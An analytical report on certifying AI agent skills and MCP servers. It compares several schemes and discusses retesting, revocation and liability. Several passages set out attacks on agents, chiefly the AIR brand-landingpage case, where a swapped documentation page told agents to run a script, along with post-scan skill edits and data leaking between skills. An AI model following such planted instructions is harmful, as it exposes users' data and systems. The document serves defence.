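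In another test, ten families of language models wrote 4,816 harmful requests and 4,908 harmless ones. The open-source version of Metere's software blocked 76.3% of the harmful requests and 0.0% of the harmless ones. Metere attributes the shortfall to requests that the models failed to make harmful, and reports that the software blocked every request with a recognisable fault. If "recognisable" means detectable by the criterion, that result is close to true by definition. Both experiments used Metere's own software, and neither tested it on a labelled collection of skills.

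### A manifest that anyone can fill in

OWASP has also proposed a common file format, the *Universal Skill Format v1.0*, that could carry both a contract and a test result. It is a manifest that lists the files a skill may read and write, the hosts it may contact and the tools it may call. It can also forbid changes to the files that store an agent's memory and identity, a restriction that Metere's vocabulary lacks. Other fields hold a risk tier, a hash of the contents, a signature, and the name, date and result of a scan.

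Much of a contract for house-style would fit in the manifest, which could block all hosts and name the report and its copy. But shell access is a yes-or-no field in OWASP's example. House-style has to start one bundled script, so it would probably need a "yes", which would also allow every other command.

The scan result is the weakest part. The manifest's author fills it in, and the format does not call for a signature from the scanner's maker, so an attacker can type "pass". A registry could run the named scanner again, but then it would not need the author's result. The scan result is also not a required field, every rule in the format is a "should" rather than a "must", and OWASP names nobody to check manifests or withdraw false ones.

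OWASP's list of risks offers guidance but no certification. The June 2026 edition is version 0.5 of an incubator project, and OWASP aims to have at least two major registries adopt the format. The list recommends behavioural scanning, but its sample sandbox runs a script for up to 30 seconds with no network and no agent. House-style would pass because its upload exists only as an instruction to the agent.

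### Two schemes for MCP servers

The MCP Server Security Standard is a volunteer project that covers tools but not skills. MCP Security Standard's *MCP Server Security Standard (MSSS)* (2026), the project's overview, describes a draft released for public comment on 15 January 2026. The project advertises 24 security requirements, called controls, but documents only 23. The missing one, monitoring the running server for tampering, belongs to the top compliance level, so nobody can yet show that a server fully meets that level. MCP Security Standard's *Compliance Levels* (2026) sets out who checks servers at each level.

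| Level | Intended for | Controls | Who checks | Badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal projects | 6 | The developer, with a questionnaire | "Compliant" |
| 2 | Internal team tools | 12 | The developer, with automated scans | "Compliant" |
| 3 | Products with customers | 18 | An internal security team or an outside auditor | "Certified" |
| 4 | Regulated or critical services | 24 | An outside firm that tries to break in | "Certified" |

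A developer can complete level 1 in an hour or two. At level 3, "certified" may mean only that the publisher's own staff did the audit, which few users would guess from the word.

Most of the controls protect an honestly run server from outsiders. The six at level 1 include checking file paths, validating web addresses and keeping passwords out of logs. The operator of a mail tool that secretly copies every message could truthfully claim all six. Even the level 4 control that restricts outgoing traffic might not stop the copying, because the copy could leave through the same mail server as the original. An outside firm might notice it, but level 4 requires the firm to look for ways into the server, not for dishonesty by the operator.

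The project's documents also disagree on the number of levels. The core text, MCP Security Standard's *MCP Server Security Standard (MSSS)* (2025), has three instead of four, so "level 3" is the top level in one document and the second-highest in the other. The overview lists one adopter, a server directory called MCP-Hub, and a certification programme planned for the last quarter of 2026. Progress seems to have stopped, since SkillsIndex's directory entry for the project, *mcp-server-security-standard*, marks it as stale and dates the last change to six months earlier.

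Microsoft runs a scheme that does test tools in use. Before it offers an MCP server to all Copilot users, the server has to go through the following steps:

1. The publisher verifies its business and shows that it owns or controls the server. It then submits a description of the interface, documentation and a test account.
2. Automated checks look for errors in the package and for basic policy violations.
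3. Reviewers call every tool with the test account and compare its behaviour with the documentation.
4. If the server uses AI or acts on users' data, Microsoft also tries normal, unusual and hostile scenarios, and the publisher must fix any unsafe behaviour.
5. Microsoft publishes the server with the publisher's name and its certification status.

This scheme comes closest, among those for tools, to a behavioural test with consequences. Microsoft controls access to Copilot, monitors certified servers and can act against a publisher whose server gets worse. But the required package does not include the server's code, so the reviewers would not see that the mail tool secretly copies messages. The publisher also sets up the test account, so a dishonest operator could copy messages from every account except that one.

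Users also cannot tell from the certification status which hostile scenarios Microsoft tried, and another laboratory couldn't repeat the review from it.

A server without the certificate can still reach people in a single organisation. *How to get your MCP server into Microsoft Copilot*, by the software vendor Tallyfy, says that anyone who builds an agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio can attach a server by its address without submitting it for review. Microsoft's *Introducing Model Context Protocol (MCP) in Copilot Studio* adds that when the server changes, the agent automatically picks up its new actions. This is convenient, but it means that two servers in the same product can have gone through very different checks.

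### Certificates and scores for whole agents

AIUC-1 is a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines certification with insurance for AI agents. The standard applies to a company's agent product. Prediction Guard, a vendor of AI governance software, lists the standard's six areas as security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The security area includes adversarial testing and protection against planted instructions.

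Such a certificate can help a company choose which agent to buy, but it provides little information about an add-on. If a customer later installs house-style in a certified agent, the agent follows instructions that no auditor has examined. RiskRubric, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a similar limit. It began with letter grades for language models and now has a suite for agents. A registry could not use a model's good grade to decide whether to accept a particular skill.

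*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for scoring agents. The four authors work at China Mobile and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is a draft by individuals that the IETF has not endorsed, and it expires on 6 January 2027.

The draft has 55 measures, each scored as the percentage of test cases that the agent passes. Weighted averages combine these scores into a total out of 100, and an agent below 60 counts as high-risk. One measure concerns skills. The tester installs a harmful skill and checks whether the agent blocks it. OpenClaw scored 0 because it neither checked the skill's source nor isolated its script. This shows OpenClaw's developers what to fix, but the tester already knew that the skill was harmful, whereas a registry has to determine whether a skill is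 harmful.

A skills standard should copy the draft's rule that an agent with any medium- or high-risk defect cannot get the low-risk rating, whatever its total score. SkillTester's label has no such rule, so good marks elsewhere can offset data theft. Han and colleagues also forbid test attacks that someone could use directly and allow only synthetic ones. This would be a problem for a skills standard because laboratories could not test with real malicious skills, and scanners perform very differently on real and synthetic ones.

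The published scores are also inconsistent. Chen's *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, a set of slides for an IETF meeting, gives OpenClaw a total of 9.09, but the draft's weights and category scores give 15.5. One category score is 25 points, even though both measures under it scored 0. Changing that score to 0 gives a total of 9.8, which still doesn't match, and the weights on the slides add up to 102%. OpenClaw is high-risk by any of these totals. But the draft also lets testers adjust the weights to suit the agent and the industry, so two laboratories could run identical tests on an agent near the boundary between two ratings and rate it differently.

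The main proposals compare as follows.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | Does anyone run it? | What a pass permits | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metere's levels (research proposal) | One version of a skill | A signer whom the operator trusts | From the tested level | Fewer requests for approval | The operator |
| Universal Skill Format (proposal) | One version of a skill | Not specified | Not required | Whatever a registry decides | Not specified |
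| MCP Server Security Standard (draft) | An MCP server | The developer, an internal team or an outside firm | From level 3 | Use of a badge | Not specified |
| Microsoft's review (in use) | An MCP server, tested from outside | Microsoft | Yes, every tool | Release to all Copilot users | Microsoft |
| AIUC-1 (in use) | A company's agent product | An outside auditor | Yes | A certificate to show customers | The certifier |
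| Han and colleagues (individual draft) | An agent | Any tester | Yes | A low-risk rating, which supports wide use | Not specified |

No scheme in the table has an independent body run each submitted skill with an agent and publish what happened. The design of Metere's tested level comes closest.

A public body might eventually provide a shared test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, asked for information on agent security between January and March 2026, which OWASP calls the first formal US government request on the subject. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project that took over MCP from Anthropic in December 2025, could also host a shared test because it does not depend on a single registry or scanner.

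### What Google's app assessments suggest

Google has required security assessments of other companies' software for years. Apps that read a user's Gmail messages, for example, generally have to pass one if they store that data on their own servers or send it through them. The assessment now belongs to the App Defense Alliance, which Google founded in 2019 and which moved to the Linux Foundation in 2023.

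The developer pays a laboratory authorised by the alliance. Google's early guidance put the fee at $15,000 to $75,000 or more. The alliance later introduced cheaper tiers, in which a developer can scan its own app and have a laboratory check the results. Developers must repeat the assessment every year.

At the lowest of those early fees, a single assessment of each of the 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected would cost about $1.5 billion. Most skills are free, and many have a single author. A certifier could afford manual assessment only for a few skills, such as those that handle payments or company credentials, and would need an automated test for the rest.

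The laboratory is independent of Google and has no stake in the app, but the developer chooses and pays it, so a laboratory known for strictness may lose customers. Authorisation limits this problem because the alliance can drop a laboratory that passes bad apps, but only after someone notices those apps.

The scheme's main strength is that developers have a reason to cooperate even if no user looks for a badge, because those who don't renew can lose access to users' data. A registry could create a similar incentive by showing only certified skills in search results, or a harness could let only certified skills run without approval. However, the assessment mainly covers weaknesses that an outsider could exploit in an honest developer's app. Certifying skills also requires detecting dishonest authors, which is harder because they will design their skills to pass.

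### Do certificates mislead users?

Certificates might make users less safe by persuading them that a skill needs no further thought. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) identifies three problems with security benchmarks for agents: flaws in the benchmark, results that go out of date, and uncertainty about what an agent will do when it runs. A certificate based on such a benchmark would have all three problems, and a one-word badge would hide them. OWASP cites an article by the security company Snyk that calls skill scanners "false security" because pattern-matching scanners miss most critical threats. Han and colleagues warn that their own scores may lead readers to assume absolute security, or to apply one version's score to a whole product line.

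The benefit of certification depends heavily on how users react to it. Suppose a test catches 80% of malicious skills, and malicious skills are rare. A certified skill is then about one-fifth as likely to be malicious as an untested one. If users respond by installing more than five times as many skills, they will install more malicious ones than before. They could also lose the benefit by giving certified skills access to accounts they would otherwise have protected.

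Attackers also have more to gain from a certificate than most honest authors do, because nobody knows them and they need to look trustworthy. An attacker can keep submitting versions until one passes. A certifier should therefore link submissions by the same publisher, investigate repeated failures and avoid telling the author exactly which check a harmful skill failed. An attacker could get around the linking by opening a new account for each attempt, which is one reason for Microsoft to verify businesses.

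The reply is that these objections apply to vague certificates. Han and colleagues recommend publishing a test's target, environment and limits along with its score. A narrow certificate for a version of house-style without the upload could read: "On 1 October 2026, we ran version 1.4 of house-style 29 times with each of three agents. It read the chosen report, wrote one copy and contacted no outside host. We did not test password-protected reports." This gives useful information to users with ordinary reports and makes clear that the results do not cover password-protected ones.

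Grades can help for the same reason. They can show a user whether a laboratory ran a skill or its author merely described it. But the wording has to make the difference obvious, as "tested by an outside laboratory" and "described by its author" do and terms like "certified" and "compliant" do not.

Narrow certificates do not help the many people who will never read past the badge, however careful the wording. It would be better for the harness to act on the certificate. If the certificate records that house-style contacted no host, the harness can block its network access. The upload then fails whatever triggers it, whether or not the user has read the certificate.

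This works only for limits that a harness can enforce. It would not stop house-style from changing a sales figure in a file it is allowed to edit. For harms like that, a certificate is still only evidence about past runs and could give false assurance. Certificates seem worth having if they record specific limits that harnesses enforce, but a general "secure" badge could easily do more harm than good.

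### Who pays and who is liable

A single automated run is cheap. Paying people to examine the alarms, settle disputes and maintain the mock services costs much more, and a certification scheme has to decide who covers that cost.

If the publisher pays for certification, attackers must pay for every attempt, but so must hobbyists who give their skills away. The publisher will also prefer a lenient laboratory. The certifier can reduce the pressure on laboratories to be lenient by assigning the laboratory itself and charging the same fee for a fail as for a pass. If the registry pays, authors can submit at no charge, but the registry benefits from a large catalogue and few rejections. Companies that rely on agents have the strongest interest in an accurate result, but each would rather let another company pay for a test whose results everyone can read.

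An insurer has a different incentive, because it loses money when a certificate is wrong. Combining certification with insurance, as AIUC-1 does, is attractive for this reason. But an insurer cares about the losses it covers, and a user whose private messages leak may suffer harm that never leads to a claim.

Splitting the cost of testing would probably work best. The registry would pay for a basic automated test of every submission, and publishers would pay for a fuller one if their skills handle money, credentials or company data. Large users could help pay for the shared mock services and test collections, which no single publisher has much reason to fund.

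Liability is less settled. When a certified skill steals a report, the victim might seek compensation from the skill's author, the registry, the laboratory or the company that deployed the agent. The author of a malicious skill is clearly at fault but may be impossible to find. The others have usually tried to limit their responsibility in advance. OpenClaw says that an audit is no guarantee, and the MCP Server Security Standard comes without warranties. Microsoft makes publishers responsible for keeping a certified server compliant.

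The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and its new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and this exemption probably covers many skills. Because the directive concerns defective products, it does not directly settle what a laboratory owes to someone who relied on its certificate, which will depend on contracts and national law.

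A standard can at least make clear what the laboratory is responsible for. The laboratory should answer for the facts it certifies, namely that it ran this version under these conditions and that the published log is complete. If it invented runs or left out a violation, it should bear the cost. It should not be responsible for attacks that appear under conditions it openly said it had not tested. No laboratory could insure against those, and the ones willing to accept that responsibility anyway would probably be the least careful.

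## Keeping a certificate valid after updates and in combination

A laboratory that certifies the house-style skill vouches for one version in one setting. Either can change on a user's machine the next day, and the skill's publisher may not be involved in the change.

| What changes | Who can change it | Example | Can the harness detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | The publisher, or anyone who takes over its account | A new version adds the upload step | Yes |
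| A dependency | The maintainers of that package | The formatting script installs the newest release of a document library | Yes, if the certificate fixes the exact release |
| A web page that the agent reads | The owner of the page | An online style guide gains an instruction to run a program | Only by comparing it with a stored copy |
| A remote tool's description | The tool's operator | A spelling checker adds a function that saves documents | Yes |
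| A remote tool's code | The tool's operator | The spelling checker starts keeping every text it receives | No |
| The agent's model | The user or the model's provider | The new model follows an instruction that the old one refused | Usually, but a provider may change a model without renaming it |
| The other installed skills | The user | The user adds a skill that sends messages | Yes |

Registries can miss even a change to the skill's own files. Orca Security, a cloud security company, studied an unnamed marketplace that scanned skills when it first listed them and again only when they became popular. Orca's researchers submitted a harmless skill, waited for it to pass, then added malicious instructions to its repository. New users received the changed files, while the marketplace still displayed the clean scan result for the original files.

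### A skill that changed without changing

In June 2026, the security company AIR described an attack that required no change to the skill's files. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which designs web pages with Google's tool Stitch. A repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) accepted the skill, and AIR advertised it on Instagram.

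The skill contained instructions to install Stitch's software kit by following the documentation at a link. The link went to a domain that AIR controlled, where the agent at first found the genuine documentation. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker's script could have done anything the agent could do.

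Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reconstructed the attack from its traces on GitHub and found no malicious line in the file. The file instructed the agent to treat the documentation as the "ground truth", install the kit if it was missing, and handle the setup without bothering the user. A legitimate skill for a new product could reasonably include all of this. Only the address was wrong, and users would have had to know Google's real address to notice.

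At least one scanner noticed the link. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit published on skills.sh, rated the skill safe on 2 May. Nine days earlier, its audit of a skill with the same name had listed the address but taken it for "the vendor's domain". Checking who owned the domain might have exposed the attack before AIR changed anything. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) shows that the site's scanner rated a very similar skill suspicious, partly because the skill told the agent to install the Stitch kit without declaring where the kit came from. It is unclear whether AIR also wrote that skill.

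AIR sells security products and was about to launch its own skill marketplace, so its claims need outside support.

| What AIR claims | Evidence from outside AIR |
|---|---|
| The skill's files contained no harmful code | Hoppe read the SKILL.md file and found none |
| A popular repository accepted the skill | The file was still there on 23 September |
| The link did not lead to Google | The address in the file is not Google's address for Stitch |
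| Every scanner that AIR tried rated the skill safe | Gen Agent Trust Hub's audits confirm this for one scanner |
| AIR replaced the page after people had installed the skill | This is AIR's own account, but others have shown that the method works |
| The attack reached about 26,000 agents | Unconfirmed |

The registry page, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), shows about 27,500 installs, but this doesn't confirm the last claim, because people often install software they never use, and Orca found that anyone could inflate the install count on the marketplace it studied. AIR says it counted the agents that sent back an address. If most of them came through skills.sh, about 95% of the installs must have led to an agent running the new instructions, which seems high for any skill. The real number of agents could be much lower, and the attack would still work.

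A behavioural test would probably have passed brand-landingpage too, because in the skill's first weeks an agent in a sandbox would have read the genuine documentation and installed the genuine kit. A laboratory therefore has to freeze the contents of such a page along with the skill's files, or exclude the page from the certificate.

### Binding a certificate to exact contents

Some scanners already tie their results to a specific version. Socket's *landing-page-design* (2026), an audit of another skill, includes a 40-character identifier for the version Socket examined. The identifier helps only if the user's harness compares it with the installed copy.

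Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, makes that comparison a condition of access. Zhou's "capability-bound certificate" covers an agent and all its tools, and it works like this:

1. **List the tools.** For each tool, the issuer records an identifier, a version, a hash of the source code, and the tool's permissions.
2. **Hash the list.** The issuer puts the entries in a fixed order and format and computes one SHA-256 hash of the whole list. A change to any entry, such as a wider permission, produces a different hash.
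3. **Sign the certificate.** The certificate contains this hash, the name and version of the agent's model, and the dates between which it is valid.
4. **Check at run time.** When the agent asks to use a credential, such as the login for a mail account, a verifier checks the signatures and computes the hash again from the agent's current tools.
5. **Allow or refuse.** If the two hashes differ, the verifier refuses. If they match, it checks the limits in the certificate and whether the issuer has revoked it.

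In one of Zhou's examples, an agent certified to write and test code gains a web browser. The new tool changes the hash, so the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises the new set of tools. Zhou found that the check takes about 97 microseconds, which is fast enough to repeat at every request.

The same method would work for agent skills if the hash covered every file in the skill's folder, including SKILL.md. The skill must not be able to tamper with the program that computes the hash, and that program has to hash the same files that the agent loads. Otherwise, a skill could give the verifier its certified files and give the agent different ones.

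The issuer has no source code to hash for a closed tool, so Zhou hashes the public description instead, which consists of the tool's name, version and the format of its requests and answers. If the operator of a mail tool changed the code to copy every message to a second address, the description and its hash could stay the same. Zhou relies on code hashes to detect a tool that somebody has replaced under the same name and version, so closed tools lack this protection. Checking a closed tool against its certificate can reveal a new function or a changed description, but only new tests could reveal that the old functions behave differently.

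Zhou also leaves the agent's memory and the user's preferences out of the hash. Including them would void the certificate in almost every conversation. But leaving them out means a skill could save a harmful standing instruction in the agent's memory without changing the hash, so the harness has to control writes to memory separately.

A similar problem arises when a provider changes a hosted model without renaming it. Zhou suggests repeating recorded requests and comparing the answers. The bound has the same form as the one for clean runs, so after 29 matching answers a tester could be 95% confident that the model differs on less than about 10% of requests. However, Zhou found that consistency varied by a factor of 5.8 across nine models. If a model often gives different answers to the same request, a mismatch is poor evidence that the provider has replaced it.

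### Two skills that pass separately and fail together

Suppose a user has installed two skills that each pass their tests. One is a clean version of house-style, which reads a report and contacts no outside host. The other is team-update, a hypothetical skill that posts a summary of the day's work to a channel shared with clients. Its contract allows it to post there but not to read the user's files.

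The user formats a confidential sales report in the morning and asks for the team update in the afternoon, in the same session. The sales figures are still in the agent's context, so the agent includes them in the summary. The clients now have the figures, even though house-style contacted no host and team-update opened no file. An attacker could make this more likely by adding an ordinary-looking instruction to team-update to include "the key numbers from today's documents".

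A set of n skills contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 skills contain 4,950. At SkillDetonate's average of 153 seconds per run, one machine would need almost nine days to test every pair once and about 254 days to test every pair 29 times. The 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected form about 4.8 billion pairs, and testing for attacks that need three skills would take far more runs.

With a covering array, a tester could install every pair among 100 skills together in ten runs, most of them with about half of the skills installed. But this leak shows up only if the agent uses both skills and reads the private file before it sends the message, so the tester would still have to design tasks that connect each pair.

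Limits that the harness enforces at run time scale better than testing every pair of skills. The harness would record that the session contains the sales report. When the agent tried to post to the clients' channel, the harness would check whether data from that report may go there and, if not, refuse or ask the user. 100 skills would need 100 contracts and one shared check. Adding another skill would require one more contract, whereas pairwise testing would require testing 100 more pairs.

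The limits have to apply wherever the data goes. If the harness checked each action only against the contract of the skill that requested it, it would allow the post, because team-update may post to that channel. Because an agent can paraphrase what it has read, the harness would have to treat everything the agent writes after reading the report as possibly confidential. This would sometimes block a harmless message, such as one about lunch. The user could avoid this by writing the message in a new session, as long as the agent's memory did not carry the figures over.

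Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a related safeguard for networks of agents in *InterSAGE*, in which permissions can only become narrower as they pass from the developer to the operator and on to the running agent. If a company forbade posting to clients, no skill could then restore that permission. Zou and colleagues point out that agents form workflows whose permissions nobody can calculate in advance, which is a good reason to enforce limits during the run. They present a design and leave proofs and performance measurements to later papers.

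Some combined harms would remain. One skill could use only permitted file access to alter the style guide that another follows. Skills can also interfere with each other's installation. In another of Orca's demonstrations, a skill told the agent to install a second skill, which replaced a legitimate one of the same name without a warning. The harness should therefore identify skills by hash and require approval before one skill installs another. Testers should still run the pairs of skills that publishers recommend using together.

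### When a certificate needs a new test

A full retest repeats the whole procedure. A partial retest could consist of five runs with each agent instead of 29, using requests chosen to reach the changed parts. The following rules would be workable.

| Change | Effect on the certificate | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the skill's files | It does not cover the new version, but still covers the old one | Partial if the change adds no action, target or dependency, otherwise full |
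| A new release of a dependency | It does not cover the skill with that release | Partial, including installation |
| A change to a web page that gives instructions | It covers only the stored copy of the page | Full before the agent may use the new page |
| A change to a remote tool's description | Void | Full |
| A possible change to a remote tool's code | Valid only until a short expiry date | Regular tests at unannounced times |
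| A new model in the user's agent | The main verdict stands, but the results for the old model do not apply | The part of the test that uses common agents |
| Another installed skill | Still valid for each skill separately | None, if the harness enforces limits on the session |

An edit to SKILL.md should never count as minor just because it contains no code, since the harmful step in house-style is one English sentence. A publisher could also spread an attack over several small updates, each of which qualifies for a partial retest. To prevent this, the laboratory should compare every new version with the last one that passed a full test, and fully test a random share of small updates.

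### Expiry and revocation

An expiry date limits how long a mistaken or outdated certificate can do damage. The certificates that secure web connections already expire. Unmitigated Risk's *Another Sleeping Giant* reports that their maximum life fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days by March 2029.

Even a 47-day certificate would have lasted too long for brand-landingpage. If issued on 2 May, when the skill first appeared on skills.sh, it would have expired on 18 June, four days before AIR published its account. Expiry is a fallback for changes nobody can observe, such as those on a remote tool's server. A skill whose files and dependencies are fixed could reasonably keep its certificate for a year, while a remote tool might need a new test every month.

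Revocation has to work faster, and removing a skill from a registry is not enough. Removal stops new downloads from that site but does not delete copies on users' machines. A registry rescan, such as ClawHub's daily one, does not by itself reach those copies either. Pluto Security's *Supply Chain Risks of Agent Skills* warns that malicious skills can also survive in other registries that copied them. The file that Hoppe examined was still in its repository three months after AIR had publicly described the attack.

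The certifier should publish a signed list of revoked hashes, and each harness should download it at least daily and check it before loading a skill. A harness that cannot get a recent list should treat its skills as uncertified and ask for approval before they send data or delete anything. Because the list contains hashes, it also covers exact copies under other names. An attacker could change one character to get a new hash, but the altered copy would have no certificate.

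Blocking the skill does not undo what it has already done. Brand-landingpage included instructions for the agent to install software machine-wide in most cases, and that software would remain after the user deleted the skill. A revocation notice should therefore list the programs, scheduled jobs and saved instructions that the skill may have left behind, and any passwords or keys that the user needs to replace.

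### Labelling skills that depend on live content

Many useful skills need content that changes, such as weather reports or current prices. Scanners already label some of these cases. One audit on skills.sh flags a "runtime URL that controls agent", meaning an address whose contents can direct the agent while it works. Snyk's *claude* (2026), an audit of the skill of the same name, rates the skill a medium risk because its update check reads a list of version numbers from GitHub.

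That list could in principle contain planted instructions, but the skill needs it only for comparing numbers. If the same warning appeared on every skill that reads a web page, users would soon ignore it. Three labels would be more informative:

- **Fixed content.** The certificate covers every file, dependency and page that the skill uses.
- **Live data.** The skill reads changing information but does not need to follow instructions in it. The test should include a version of the page with planted instructions.
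- **Live instructions.** The skill tells the agent to follow a page, or to install whatever the page recommends. The certificate does not cover what the agent does after the page changes.

For brand-landingpage, the last label could read: "This skill installs software by following a web page that the page's owner can change at any time. We tested the page as it was on 2 May 2026." The label should also name the domain's owner, which would have prompted the laboratory to ask why the page did not belong to Google.

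The owner of a linked domain can change as well. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, an announcement by AIR's investor, describes 925 skills that relied on dead links. AIR reportedly registered the links and gained control of about 134,000 agents that had installed those skills. These figures also come from AIR. Still, anyone who registers a lapsed domain can decide what agents read there, even if the skill's author is honest and has changed nothing.

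Skill authors could avoid the label for live instructions by including the page in the skill's folder and publishing a new version when it changes. Alternatively, the harness could give the agent the laboratory's stored copy. Either option gives the laboratory a fixed text to test, but the instructions could become outdated, which is inconvenient for a product that changes every week.

### What frequent updates would cost authors

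At 153 seconds a run, a retest of 29 runs with each of three agents takes about 3.7 hours of machine time, and a partial retest of five runs with each takes about 38 minutes. A queue at the laboratory or a dispute over an alarm could delay a release for much longer.

Frequent updates also produce more false alarms. At SkillSentry's false-positive rate of 4.15%, an author publishing 50 harmless versions a year would face about two false alarms if the errors were independent. But the same harmless feature might trigger an alarm in every version. The laboratory should record the alarms it has cleared and reopen one only when the relevant part of the skill changes.

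These costs would be hardest on unpaid authors who release many small versions. Netresearch's *Security Audit Skill* (2026), a free skill for checking code, has reached version 2.11.14. Netresearch could submit one stable version a month and leave the others uncertified. Users could then stay on the certified version or accept more approval requests to get the newest features.

An urgent security fix needs a different rule, because waiting would leave users with a version that attackers already know how to exploit. The harness could run the fixed version at once under a provisional certificate while the laboratory tests it, keeping the old contract and allowing no new hosts, files or permissions. The provisional certificate should expire within a few days, and the laboratory should limit how often a publisher can ask for one, because an attacker could otherwise call every update urgent.
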